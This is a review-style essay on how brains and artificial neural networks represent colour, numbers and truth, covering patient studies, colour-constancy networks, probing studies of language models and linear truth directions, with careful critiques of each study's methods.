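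The case of RDS is weaker evidence that sorting and naming follow separate routes. If the brain computes hue, then a category from the hue, then a name from the category, damage to the last step would impair naming but leave sorting intact, as in RDS. If the brain instead derives both the category and the name directly from hue, damage to the naming route would produce the same pattern. Only damage to the category step would distinguish the two arrangements, because it would impair naming in the first but not in the second.

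| Damaged step | If the name comes from the category | If category and name come separately from hue |
|---|---|---|
| hue | sorting and naming both fail | sorting and naming both fail |
| category | sorting and naming both fail | only sorting fails |
| name | only naming fails | only naming fails |

A patient who named colours normally but couldn't sort them would suggest that naming and sorting use different representations. The nearest case comes from *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours*, which describes people with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about words and things. They could still tell similar colours apart and name red, green, blue and yellow, but they couldn't name secondary colours such as orange and had difficulty grouping colours into categories. Their perception and short-term memory were also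 better for colours near red, green and blue than for those in between, so the damage seems to have spared the same parts of colour space across tasks. Partial damage to a category step shared by naming and sorting would explain these results as well as separate representations would.

Cortical achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision after damage to visual cortex, belongs in the first row of the table. The cones still work, so the condition shows that signals from the eye are not enough for normal colour judgements. It can't show whether sorting and naming use different representations, because both arrangements depend on the lost stage.

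The evidence for separate routes is stronger for naming and recall. Veronelli and colleagues studied a patient, AA, who named seen colours poorly but knew the colours of objects. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues cite a report by Luzzatti and Davidoff (1994) of the reverse pattern, impaired recall of object colours with preserved colour naming. If one ability were a necessary step towards the other, damage to that step should impair both, so the two reports together make a single chain unlikely. The routes could still share stages before they divide or after they rejoin.

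RDS also shows that people can find a colour's name in more than one way. When he hesitated over a patch, he often thought of an object first: "this is the color of blood; it must be red". If this strategy worked as he described, he was using his knowledge of blood to find a word that the colour itself no longer brought to mind.

### Knowing the colours of things

Stored knowledge of this kind might come from seeing objects or from hearing about them. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* reviews earlier imaging work which found that thinking about the colour of a rose activates parts of the visual cortex that also respond to seen colours. This suggests that the stored knowledge derives from vision. But *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites reports that people blind from birth acquire conceptual knowledge much like that of sighted people, including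 knowledge that others usually get by looking. Someone who has never seen a colour can learn from other people that bananas are yellow, and must then store that fact in a form not derived from colour vision.

Sighted people learn the colours of objects both by seeing them and by hearing about them, but having two sources of knowledge doesn't prove that they have two stores. The main claim of *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* is that such knowledge in visual cortex requires a connection with the language system. If that is right, the visual store in people is not independent of language. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that macaques, which have no developed language system, also represent the usual colours of objects. The two findings can both be true, because human visual cortex may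 have come to depend on a connection that monkeys don't need. Vision can therefore be enough for a monkey to know the colours of objects, as language can be for a blind person. It is still not known whether a sighted person keeps two copies of the fact that bananas are yellow, or one copy with two sources.

### Practice at one task changes the others

In *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations*, Horiuchi and Nagai (2024) found that practising colour discrimination affected naming and hue judgements, which it should not do if the three used entirely separate representations. Over five days, 17 people practised picking out the odd one among four coloured circles, starting from the reddish pole of the L − M axis, which looks pink. Before and after the training, they judged where pink turned into orange and into purple, and which hue was unique red.

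In the group that practised with differences along the L − M axis, both boundaries of pink moved towards the trained colour, and so did unique red. In the group that practised with differences along the S axis, only the boundary between pink and purple moved reliably. A second experiment trained one group at the reddish pole and another at the opposite, bluish-green pole. Many of the shifts went in opposite directions in the two groups, so repeating the tests can't have caused them.

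Horiuchi and Nagai suggest that training expanded the perceived differences around the trained colour. Suppose the boundary of pink is 20° from the trained hue, and every hue difference near the trained hue now looks 10% larger. A hue 18.2° away (20 / 1.1) now looks as different from the trained hue as the boundary hue did before training, so the boundary moves inwards even though the rule for calling something pink is unchanged. In a third experiment, hues around the trained colour looked further apart after training, which supported this account.

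The groups were small, and the boundary between pink and purple moved the same way in both groups of the second experiment, which this account doesn't predict. Horiuchi and Nagai also couldn't tell whether the practice was needed or just looking at the same colour every day would have been enough. But either explanation implies that the tasks share something. A change in an early hue code would affect every judgement that depends on it, whether the later steps form one chain or several branches.

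One colour judgement can therefore depend on several stages. To name a square in the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, a person must compare it with its surroundings, assign it to a category and find the word, and a failure at any of these steps can prevent a correct answer. Different judgements can also depend on different stages, since a person can recall a banana's colour with nothing yellow in view and RDS could sort colours that he couldn't name. Most of the evidence fits a shared early code followed by steps that only some tasks use, and neither example requires a fully separate route for each task.

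## Do artificial networks also represent colour in stages?

Researchers can record every unit in every layer of an artificial network, which nobody can do in a brain. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) used this access to find out where in a network colour constancy arises (*Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*).

### A network that learns to discount the light

Their main network, DeepCC, received computer-rendered pictures of an object floating in a room, encoded as simulated L, M and S cone responses. It had to identify which of 1,600 Munsell chips matched the object's surface colour, under 279 natural lights. The journal version, *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (2022), notes that changes of light often shifted an object's colour by more than the difference between neighbouring chips, so a network that ignored the light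 would often choose the wrong chip. DeepCC chose the right one in 76% of pictures with lights and shapes it had never seen, whereas guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

DeepCC has five layers before its output. The first three are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the picture. The last two are fully connected, so each unit draws on the whole picture. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the network is a cascade by design.

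Flachot and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to identify the chip, and scored its answers with a colour constancy index,

1 − e / s,

where s is the distance by which the lamp shifts the surface's colour and e is the distance between the chosen chip and the correct one. For a lamp that shifts the colour by 10 units, a choice that is 2 units off scores 0.8. A probe that ignored the lamp would be about 10 units off and score about 0.

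The index rose almost linearly from the first layer to the fifth. When Flachot and colleagues removed six coloured patches from the back wall of the room, the index was unchanged in the first two layers but rose more slowly after that. The patches are a clue to the colour of the light, and the network seems to start benefiting from them only at its third layer.

Like the cone-opponent signals in the eye, DeepCC's later layers make existing information about the picture easier to extract without adding any. In the grey-card example, a system that holds both L and I has enough information to calculate the reflectance, but a weighted sum can't divide one by the other. The later layers represent reflectance in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

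The layers also differed in which colours they represented as similar. Flachot and colleagues measured how differently each layer responded to each pair of chips, arranged the chips in three dimensions to match those differences, and compared the arrangement with two colour spaces based on human judgements, the Munsell system and CIELAB, which has axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. In the early layers, many colours were bunched together in the centre. In the fourth layer, they formed an almost perfect hue circle, with lightness as the third dimension, and the match reached 91% of the variance for Munsell and 88% for CIELAB (chance would rarely exceed 10%). The match dropped in the fifth layer, probably because the network then had to choose between separate chips. The training had treated every wrong chip as equally wrong, so it gave the network no information about which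 colours look alike.

This is the closest parallel to the visual system in any of these networks, but it depends on the network's design. Flachot and colleagues trained four other networks, including two ResNets, on the same pictures. A ResNet's layers add their results to what they receive, as a transformer's do. All four networks identified surfaces more accurately than DeepCC, but the best match to CIELAB in any of their layers was 53%, so colour constancy does not require human-like colour geometry.

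For the same reason, human-like behaviour is weak evidence that a network represents colour in human-like stages. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026, *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*) report that a newer ResNet-based network behaved much like people when both had to pick out the colourless object in a scene. Its layers could still represent colour quite differently from the brain.

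### The same colours, trained for different tasks

The training task also affects how a network represents colour. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, trained several hundred small networks, each with one hidden layer. In the main comparison, every network received the same data, the share of light that each of 627 Munsell chips reflects at 61 wavelengths. Some networks learned to classify the chips by hue, some by lightness and some by saturation.

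Townsend then computed the distances between all the chips in each network's hidden layer and correlated them across networks. Networks with the same task agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.90 for hue, 0.96 for lightness and 0.81 for saturation. Between networks with different tasks, the correlation was 0.57 for hue and saturation, 0.33 for lightness and saturation, and 0.17 for hue and lightness.

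The amount of reorganisation between input and hidden layer also depended on the task. For lightness, distances in the hidden layer correlated at 0.76 with those in the input, which makes sense because a lighter chip reflects more light overall. For hue the correlation was 0.30, so those networks had to rearrange the colours much more. But each of Townsend's networks learned only one task. A network trained to judge hue, lightness and saturation together might form three representations or one that serves all three, and we can't tell which from these results.

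Colour categories can also appear in a network that nobody trained on colour. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues took a ResNet trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its output layer, leaving everything else fixed. They trained the new layer to sort coloured words into a few classes, each defined by a narrow band of hues, and then tested it on hues from the whole hue circle. They repeated this 900 times, varying the number and positions of the bands.

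When the bands moved, many of the borders between classes stayed roughly where they were, dividing the hue circle into about seven regions. If the network represented hue continuously, the borders should have moved with the bands. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48% with one of moving borders, so the network's representation of hue was more categorical than continuous but not strictly either. Ten people who did a similar matching task had borders in many of the same places, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green.

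A network with the same design, trained to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, did not develop human-like colour categories. It was trained on the same photographs, so their mix of colours can't fully explain the categories, and learning to recognise objects probably contributed. However, de Vries and colleagues examined only the final layer before the output, so their results don't show whether the categories build up gradually or whether the original output layer relied on them to recognise objects.

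### Colour learned from text

A text-only language model has no cone responses to start from, but it could still learn which colours are alike from the way people write about them. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* with three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the distances between the models' vectors for 18 common English colour words with the distances between the colours in CIELAB.

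The match was real but weak. With the words in ordinary sentences, the rank correlation reached 0.26 in BERT's best layer. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23, so capturing most of this structure did not require a many-layered model.

A linear probe trained to predict CIELAB coordinates from the vectors did much better, explaining far more of the variance than the same probe trained on shuffled colours. For simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the difference was 0.76 in BERT's best layer and 0.75 on average across its layers. The probe therefore recovered the colours almost equally well at any depth, with no sign of a stage at which they first appear. The same difference was 0.70 to 0.72 for simple counts of which words occur near each other.

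### Six language models, layer by layer

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for such a stage in larger and newer models. They studied five text-only models and PaliGemma2-3B, which also takes images. They used one dataset of 8,521 plain colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and another of 21,364 more inventive ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. They also used 122 Munsell chips. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a description.

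To compare these vectors with CIELAB, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities. For each layer, take the distance dᵢⱼ between every two descriptions i and j, and turn it into a similarity,

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²),

where σ is the median distance. Then do the same for the distances between the colours in CIELAB. Centre each table by subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, and adding the average of the whole table. If the centred entries are aᵢⱼ for the model and bᵢⱼ for CIELAB, then

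CKA = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² × Σ bᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers the whole table. In words, we multiply matching entries, add up the products, and divide by a number that removes the overall size of the two tables. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. If the patterns are unrelated, it is near 0, provided there are many items.

With few items, CKA can be well above 0 even when two systems group the items differently. Suppose one system treats red and orange as the same colour and blue as different, while another treats orange and blue as the same and red as different. Score each pair 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". After centring and scaling, the first table has the rows (1, 1, −2)/6, (1, 1, −2)/6 and (−2, −2, 4)/6, and the second has (4, −2, −2)/6, (−2, 1, 1)/6 and (−2, 1, 1)/6. Multiplying matching entries and adding the nine products gives 9/36, so CKA is 0.25.

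On the full sets of descriptions, alignment peaked in the first few layers and was about 80% lower by the last. Alignment for the 122 Munsell chips was higher and lasted through more layers. To check whether sample size alone explained this difference, Loyola and colleagues drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions and repeated the analysis on the text-only models.

| Model | Peak CKA | CKA at last layer | Layer of the peak |
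|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.257 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.254 | 0.169 | 4.4 on average, varying widely |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 | 0.140 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.103 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0 |

The decline remained after this control and appears in every model. Loyola and colleagues write in their abstract that alignment peaks in intermediate layers, but three of the five models peaked at layer 0. Layer 0 is the input embedding, the fixed vector that a model looks up for each token before any processing. In those three models, no later layer aligned the descriptions with CIELAB better than the averaged word vectors did. This fits the earlier finding that fixed word vectors do nearly as well as BERT.

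Some of the alignment may come from shared words. Loyola and colleagues report that English descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", aligned three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal". Their figures for individual models give about four times, though those for Gemma-2-2B rest on only 27 descriptions of each kind. They conclude that basic terms tie a description to a region of colour space.

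But "dark green" and "light green" would have similar averaged vectors just because both contain "green", and their colours are also fairly close in CIELAB. That would produce some alignment even if the model's vector for "green" were no closer to its vector for "blue" than to its vector for "red". Repeating the analysis with a random vector for each word would show how much of the alignment comes from shared words.

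The decline towards the last layer also has more than one possible explanation. Loyola and colleagues suggest that late layers discard perceptual structure because it doesn't help to predict the next word. But CKA depends on distances between whole vectors, which can change while the colour information stays intact. Suppose two descriptions differ by 3 along the model's colour directions and by 1 along all other directions. Colour then accounts for 9 of the 10 units of squared distance. If later layers increase the second difference to 9, colour accounts for only 9 of 90 units, even though the descriptions still differ by 3 along the colour directions.

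Loyola and colleagues also computed the CKA between descriptions of the same colours in two languages. Depending on the model, average agreement was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They interpret this as a shared colour geometry that gives way to language-specific processing. The trend isn't steady, though. In Gemma-2-9B, agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.13 halfway through the model and then recovered to 0.47.

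### Does better alignment make colour tasks easier?

Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on six colour tasks and argue that probe accuracy follows alignment. A probe that sorted descriptions into warm and cool colours reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B. They write that alignment peaks at this layer, but Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0 in both their sample-size control and a separate check on how they combined the tokens.

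The correlations are also weak support. The main example is Llama-3.1-8B, where alignment and warm/cool accuracy correlated across layers at 0.70 on the inventive descriptions. Of 120 such correlations between four measures of geometry and accuracy on five tasks, only 15 (12.5%) were statistically significant. Chance would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold, and the 120 tests overlap, so the excess is hard to interpret. The average strength, 0.38, treats positive and negative correlations alike.

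Probes did best between layers 2 and 10 on all six tasks, after alignment with CIELAB had peaked in most models. This mismatch may be more informative than the correlations. The early layers may make some colour distinctions easier to read, perhaps by combining the words of a description, even as the overall distances between colours move away from those in CIELAB. This is the study's best sign of a processing stage for colour, but it is not proof, because a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the model never uses.

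### How close is the parallel with vision?

DeepCC and the visual system both start from cone responses and end with something like categories. In the visual system, cone-opponent signals already arrange colours in a circle before they reach the cortex, but in DeepCC a clear hue circle appears only in the fourth of five layers. The difference may come partly from the stimuli, because the physiologists mostly showed plain patches and bars of colour, while DeepCC had to identify the colour of an object in a room whose lighting kept changing.

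The parallel is much weaker for text-only language models. A person names a colour by processing light, but a language model starts with the word, so it has no earlier colour signal from which to compute hue or estimate surface colour. The representations that Loyola and colleagues found look more like a set of word vectors that later layers reuse and mix with other information than like a sequence from receptor signals to names.

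Training on images might bring a model closer to human colour perception. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of 16 networks, in which CLIP, trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to the detailed pattern of human similarity judgements. Results from PaliGemma2 could have shown whether the same is true inside a language model, but Loyola and colleagues left it out of their sample-size control.

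## In how many forms does a language model hold one number?

Numbers are easier to study than colours in one respect, because for any proposed code we can calculate exactly which numbers it makes similar. A language model receives a number as a numeral such as 911, which may be a quantity, a phone number or part of an address. Several recent models, including the Llama 3 series, have a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the input for 911 is one vector rather than one for each digit. Such a model has to learn from text both that 911 is slightly less than 912 and that it ends in 1.

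### Four codes for 911

Researchers have reported four main codes. A compressed magnitude orders numbers by size but squeezes the large ones together. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, use a formula from research on human number sense, in which the distance between x and y is

1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

The formula is equivalent to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, with a tiny constant added to x and y so that it also works for 0. It gives 0.11 for 811 and 911 but 0.90 for 11 and 111, although both pairs differ by 100.

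A circular digit code gives each digit of the number its own circle, with 0 to 9 spaced evenly around it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, credits this finding to Levy and Geva (2025). In the simplest version, the digit k is at

(cos(36° × k), sin(36° × k)),

so 9 is next to 0. Digits that are j steps apart around the circle have a straight-line distance of 2 sin(18° × j). To get the distance between two numbers, we square the distances for the hundreds, tens and units, add them up and take the square root.

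Periodic components repeat every T numbers, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, report that the dominant periods are 2, 5 and 10. A component with period T puts the number n at

(cos(360° × n / T), sin(360° × n / T)).

Two numbers that differ by Δ then have a squared distance of 4 sin²(180° × Δ / T) for that period. We add the squared distances for the three periods and again take the square root.

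The last code treats a numeral as a string of characters. The distance between two numerals is their edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other.

| Distance from 911 to | Compressed magnitude | Digit circles | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 912 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 2.40 | 1 |
| 888 | 0.03 | 2.37 | 3.20 | 3 |
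| 811 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |
| 119 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

Each column has its own unit, so figures are comparable only within a column. For the digit circles, 11 counts as 011. By magnitude, 912 is the nearest number to 911 in the table and 11 is the farthest. The periodic components put 811 and 11 at the same point as 911, because all three end in 1, and put 912 farther away than 119. By edit distance, 888 is the farthest of the five, although it is only 23 less than 911.

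These are the simplest versions of the codes, and real models combine and weight them differently. The codes also overlap, so four is only a rough count. The circle for the last digit is the same as the component with period 10, and the component with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

### Which numbers do models treat as similar?

Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested how well two of the distances above predicted the ratings. Averaged over the models, compressed magnitude alone explained 61% of the variation and edit distance alone explained 21%. Together they explained 73%, about 12 percentage points more than magnitude alone. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers that share digits are often close in size.

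The balance between the two codes changed with the context. When the prompt wrapped each number in int(), which programmers use to mark an integer, edit distance alone explained 16% and magnitude 65%. With str(), which marks a string of text, edit distance alone explained 31% and magnitude 41%. Both codes were still present with either wrapper.

Models can also make mistakes when numbers are similar as strings. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time.

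Marjieh and colleagues trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one to predict the magnitude distance between two numbers and the other to predict their edit distance. The magnitude probe's output correlated at 0.92 with the true distances. The edit-distance probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance but also at 0.53 with magnitude distance, so it had hardly isolated a separate string code. Both probes read the last token of a prompt that asked for a similarity rating. By then the model may have computed how the two numbers compare, so the probes may be reading that comparison rather than how the model stores each number.

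Cacioli's preregistered preprint avoids that problem by using sentences that require no comparison. Cacioli recorded the vectors of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged each number's vectors over five sentences, and measured the distances between the averages. The logarithm of the magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation in those distances, and the number of digits explained 8–15%.

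This doesn't show that digits matter little. The number of digits is a crude measure, which can't distinguish 911 from 119. The choice of numbers also hides any last-digit code, because 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0, and such a code would add nothing to the distances between those 16. Cacioli also planned to look for periodic patterns only if the simpler models based on size fitted badly, which never happened.

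### Linear or logarithmic?

Cacioli presents these results as settling a disagreement between AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), who found logarithmic spacing, and Zhu and colleagues (2025), who concluded that models encode the value of numbers linearly. Some of the disagreement is about the word "linear", which can mean that equal differences in value have equal distances in the model, or only that a linear probe can recover the value. A linear probe that predicts log n shows an encoding that is linear in the second sense but not the first, because its spacing is logarithmic.

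Later papers differ on whether Zhu and colleagues found a representation of a number's value or of its logarithm. According to Cacioli, their probes did best when the target was the value itself. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) instead describe the probes as predicting the logarithm.

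The evidence favours logarithmic spacing. In the Llama layers where the logarithm fitted best, differences in log n explained 83–88% of the variation in Cacioli's distances, while plain differences explained 14–32%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the compressed magnitude with plain differences, the share of the ratings they could explain fell from 73% to 57%. But Cacioli points out that other smooth compressions would produce similar results.

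Whether a test can distinguish a logarithmic scale from a linear one depends partly on the range of numbers it uses. The halfway point between 900 and 999 is 948 on a logarithmic scale and 949.5 on a linear one, which is almost the same. Between 1 and 1,000, the halfway points are 32 and 500.5. A study that uses only numbers near 911 would therefore find that both scales fit about equally well.

A probe with too many free parameters can't settle the question either. The vectors in Cacioli's study had 4,096 entries and the probe had only 26 numbers to fit, so it predicted log n perfectly at every layer. It could presumably have predicted n, or a random value for each number, just as well.

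The way a probe is scored matters too. Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes on the same input embeddings and counted only the exact integer as correct. The linear probe predicts a · x + b, where x is the embedding and a and b are learned, and the logarithmic probe predicts exp(a · x + b) − 1. The third used a binary code, and the fourth used sine and cosine waves. The wave-based probe did best, with near-perfect accuracy on most models even for numbers left out of its training.

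The embeddings may still encode size. A probe's prediction for 911 counts as correct only if it is within 0.5, or about 0.05%. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear probe on Mistral-7B to predict the logarithm of numbers in simple, repetitive prompts. It explained over 99.8% of the variation, but its median error was 2.3%, or about 21 at 911. The same probe would therefore nearly always fail an exact-integer test, even though the variation it explains suggests that the model represents size almost perfectly.

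A model may also use both scales. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the compressed scale appears when the setting isn't strictly mathematical. That would make sense, because adding two numbers works directly on a linear scale, whereas adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of their product.

### Do the periodic patterns carry usable information?

To find periodic patterns, Fu and colleagues take the embeddings x₀ to x₉₉₉ of the numbers from 0 to 999 and compute

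F = (1/√N) × Σ xₙ e^(−2πin/T),

where N is 1,000 and the sum runs over all the numbers. This multiplies the embeddings by a wave that repeats every T numbers and adds up the results. If F is much larger for one period than for its neighbours, the embeddings have a "spike" at that period.

Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system that Fu and colleagues examined, including older word vectors. They appeared even when the "embedding" of a number was just a count of how often it occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A spike may therefore reflect only how common each number is, rather than anything about arithmetic.

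A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover the remainder when the number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. Fu and colleagues trained several small models on the same text and scored the probes on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes on a transformer scored 96, 64 and 85, meaning they were right for 98%, 71% and 87% of numbers. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text with a running memory, scored at chance on all three, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

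Both results are possible because a spike depends on averages. For example, the average embedding of numbers ending in 1 must differ from the average for numbers ending in 2. But if the individual embeddings are scattered widely around those averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed.

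Their transformer results also show how much a probe's accuracy depends on what it is trained to predict. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so computing the remainder from the last-digit probe's answers would give the right result at least 87% of the time. The linear probe trained directly on the remainder was right only 71% of the time, so it couldn't extract all the information that was there.

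Useful periodic structure seems to come from how numbers are used in text. When Fu and colleagues swapped number sequences between passages, so that numbers no longer matched the words around them, the transformer's score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance, but the spikes remained after both changes.

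The periodic code also persists beyond the input. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a wave-based probe trained on one middle layer of a Llama model could read numbers from most of the other layers. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that this may just be the same information carried forward in the residual stream. They also found that when these models split a longer number into several tokens, the last token holds traces of the earlier parts. The probe could recover the part just before the last token with 99% accuracy, though accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens.

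### The same number in different sentences

A number's vector at each layer changes with the sentence, although so far we have treated it as fixed. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity (such as "I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic, order and properties such as being prime.

Most of Hu and colleagues' detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics. The main directions along which the numbers varied in one type of sentence usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet after a suitable linear transformation, the vectors from two types of sentence typically correlated at 0.80–0.90. They conclude that the relations between the numbers stay constant across tasks, while the directions that encode those relations change.

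A second measure is more convincing, because correlations of this kind tend to be high when there are only a few items to match. Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled the arrangement of the numbers for one task to match the arrangement for another, and the average mismatch was about 0.010. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which number, the mismatch rose to between 0.077 and 0.273.

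They also found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was at 88.8° to the direction for magnitude, so the model could change one value without changing the other. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90° apart, so the angle doesn't require a special mechanism. The odd–even direction may be the component with period 2, found by a different method.

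A model's representation of a number also depends on how the number is written. Hu and colleagues found that digits and number words occupied separate regions with similar internal arrangements. Yuchi and colleagues found something similar for scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² for 570. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation worked almost perfectly on both. But a probe trained only on decimals explained just 56% of the variation for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. The joint probe might have found a shared direction that the other two missed, or it might have combined two separate directions.

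### How several codes could work together in arithmetic

Addition shows why a model might need more than one code for a number. To compute 47 + 38, a model can get the last digit by adding angles on the period-10 circle. The digit 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°, which add up to 540°. That is the same position as 180°, where 5 is. The model then needs only a rough estimate of the sum to get 85, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

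To identify a larger sum, a model needs a more accurate estimate of its size or another digit. If a model estimated 865 + 46 to within 2.3% and had the correct last digit, five answers would remain possible, from 891 to 931. A circle representing the tens digit would leave only 911.

There is some evidence that models do combine codes in this way. As Kadlčík and colleagues describe it, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that a language model's internal states during addition have both linear and periodic components, which together resemble a helix. A simple helix would put n at

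(n, cos(360° × n / 10), sin(360° × n / 10)),

so that one coordinate gives the size and the other two give the last digit.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers in a small Llama model (0, 4, 977 and 999) whose embeddings their wave-based probe misread. They adjusted these embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and errors in additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues took problems that models had answered wrongly and shifted the models' internal states towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Those percentages are the best results over many settings, and the researchers supplied the correct answers. The interventions show that later layers can read the wave pattern, but not how much the model normally relies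 on it.

At least one model seems to add accurately without the usual pattern. The wave-based probe worked poorly on OLMo 2 32B, yet that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Štefánik and colleagues call the pattern "almost perfectly universal", but they excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so they didn't test this one.

When a language model compares sizes, it may not use the representation of number that is easiest to detect. Cacioli asked Llama to compare amounts such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and changed its activations along the direction for magnitude. At layer 5, this affected the answers about four times as much as a change in a random direction, although it shifted probabilities by less than 3 percentage points on average. At layer 23, where the spacing of numbers was most clearly logarithmic, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random change. But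 Cacioli had found the direction using digits, and the comparisons used words. If late layers represent digits and words separately, the experiment may have changed the wrong direction there.

### Knowing which number is larger and saying so

Yuchi and colleagues found the widest gap between what a probe can decode from a model and the model's answers. They asked seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe on the models' internal states identified the larger number in 93.5–98.9% of cases, depending on the model. The models' answers were right in only 50–70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

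The gap appears only with mixed notation, since the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, reached 94% on the mixed questions. The near-perfect decoding of magnitude did not extend to numbers in real scientific papers, where the best probe for Mistral-7B explained only 51% of the variation in log magnitude, with a median error of 19%.

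Some wrong answers came from misunderstanding the task. The prompt contained one worked example, in which the second number was larger, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the example, Llama-2-7B switched to the first number. Adding more examples improved every model's accuracy, though the smaller models were still close to chance when the two numbers were nearly equal.

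The probes also had an advantage, because they were trained on 8,000 questions while the models had a single example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions, the average accuracy of their stated answers rose from 57% to 92%, compared with about 96% for the original probes. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use a comparison they were already making, or it may have improved the comparison itself. We can't tell which, because Yuchi and colleagues didn't test how changing the internal state that the probe reads affects a model's answer.

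## Does a language model use one representation of an abstract concept for every task?

A number has several properties, such as its size and its last digit, so we might expect a model to need several codes for it. Truth seems simpler, because a statement is either true or false. A model could in principle mark every true statement the same way, whether it is about cities, sums or novels. Researchers have looked hard for such a signal, partly because it could help them detect false outputs.

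### How researchers find and test a truth direction

The simplest method compares averages. A researcher runs true and false statements through the model and stores the residual stream at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where the model has already processed the whole sentence. If μ₊ is the average vector for the true statements and μ₋ the average for the false ones, the truth direction is

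v = μ₊ − μ₋.

For a new statement with vector x, the score v · x should be higher if the statement is true. Many studies instead use logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible.

To test transfer, the researcher applies a direction found on one task, unchanged, to another. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and near 0 if the direction consistently ranks false statements above true ones.

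### Evidence for a shared direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two tasks have little in common except that both use true and false statements.

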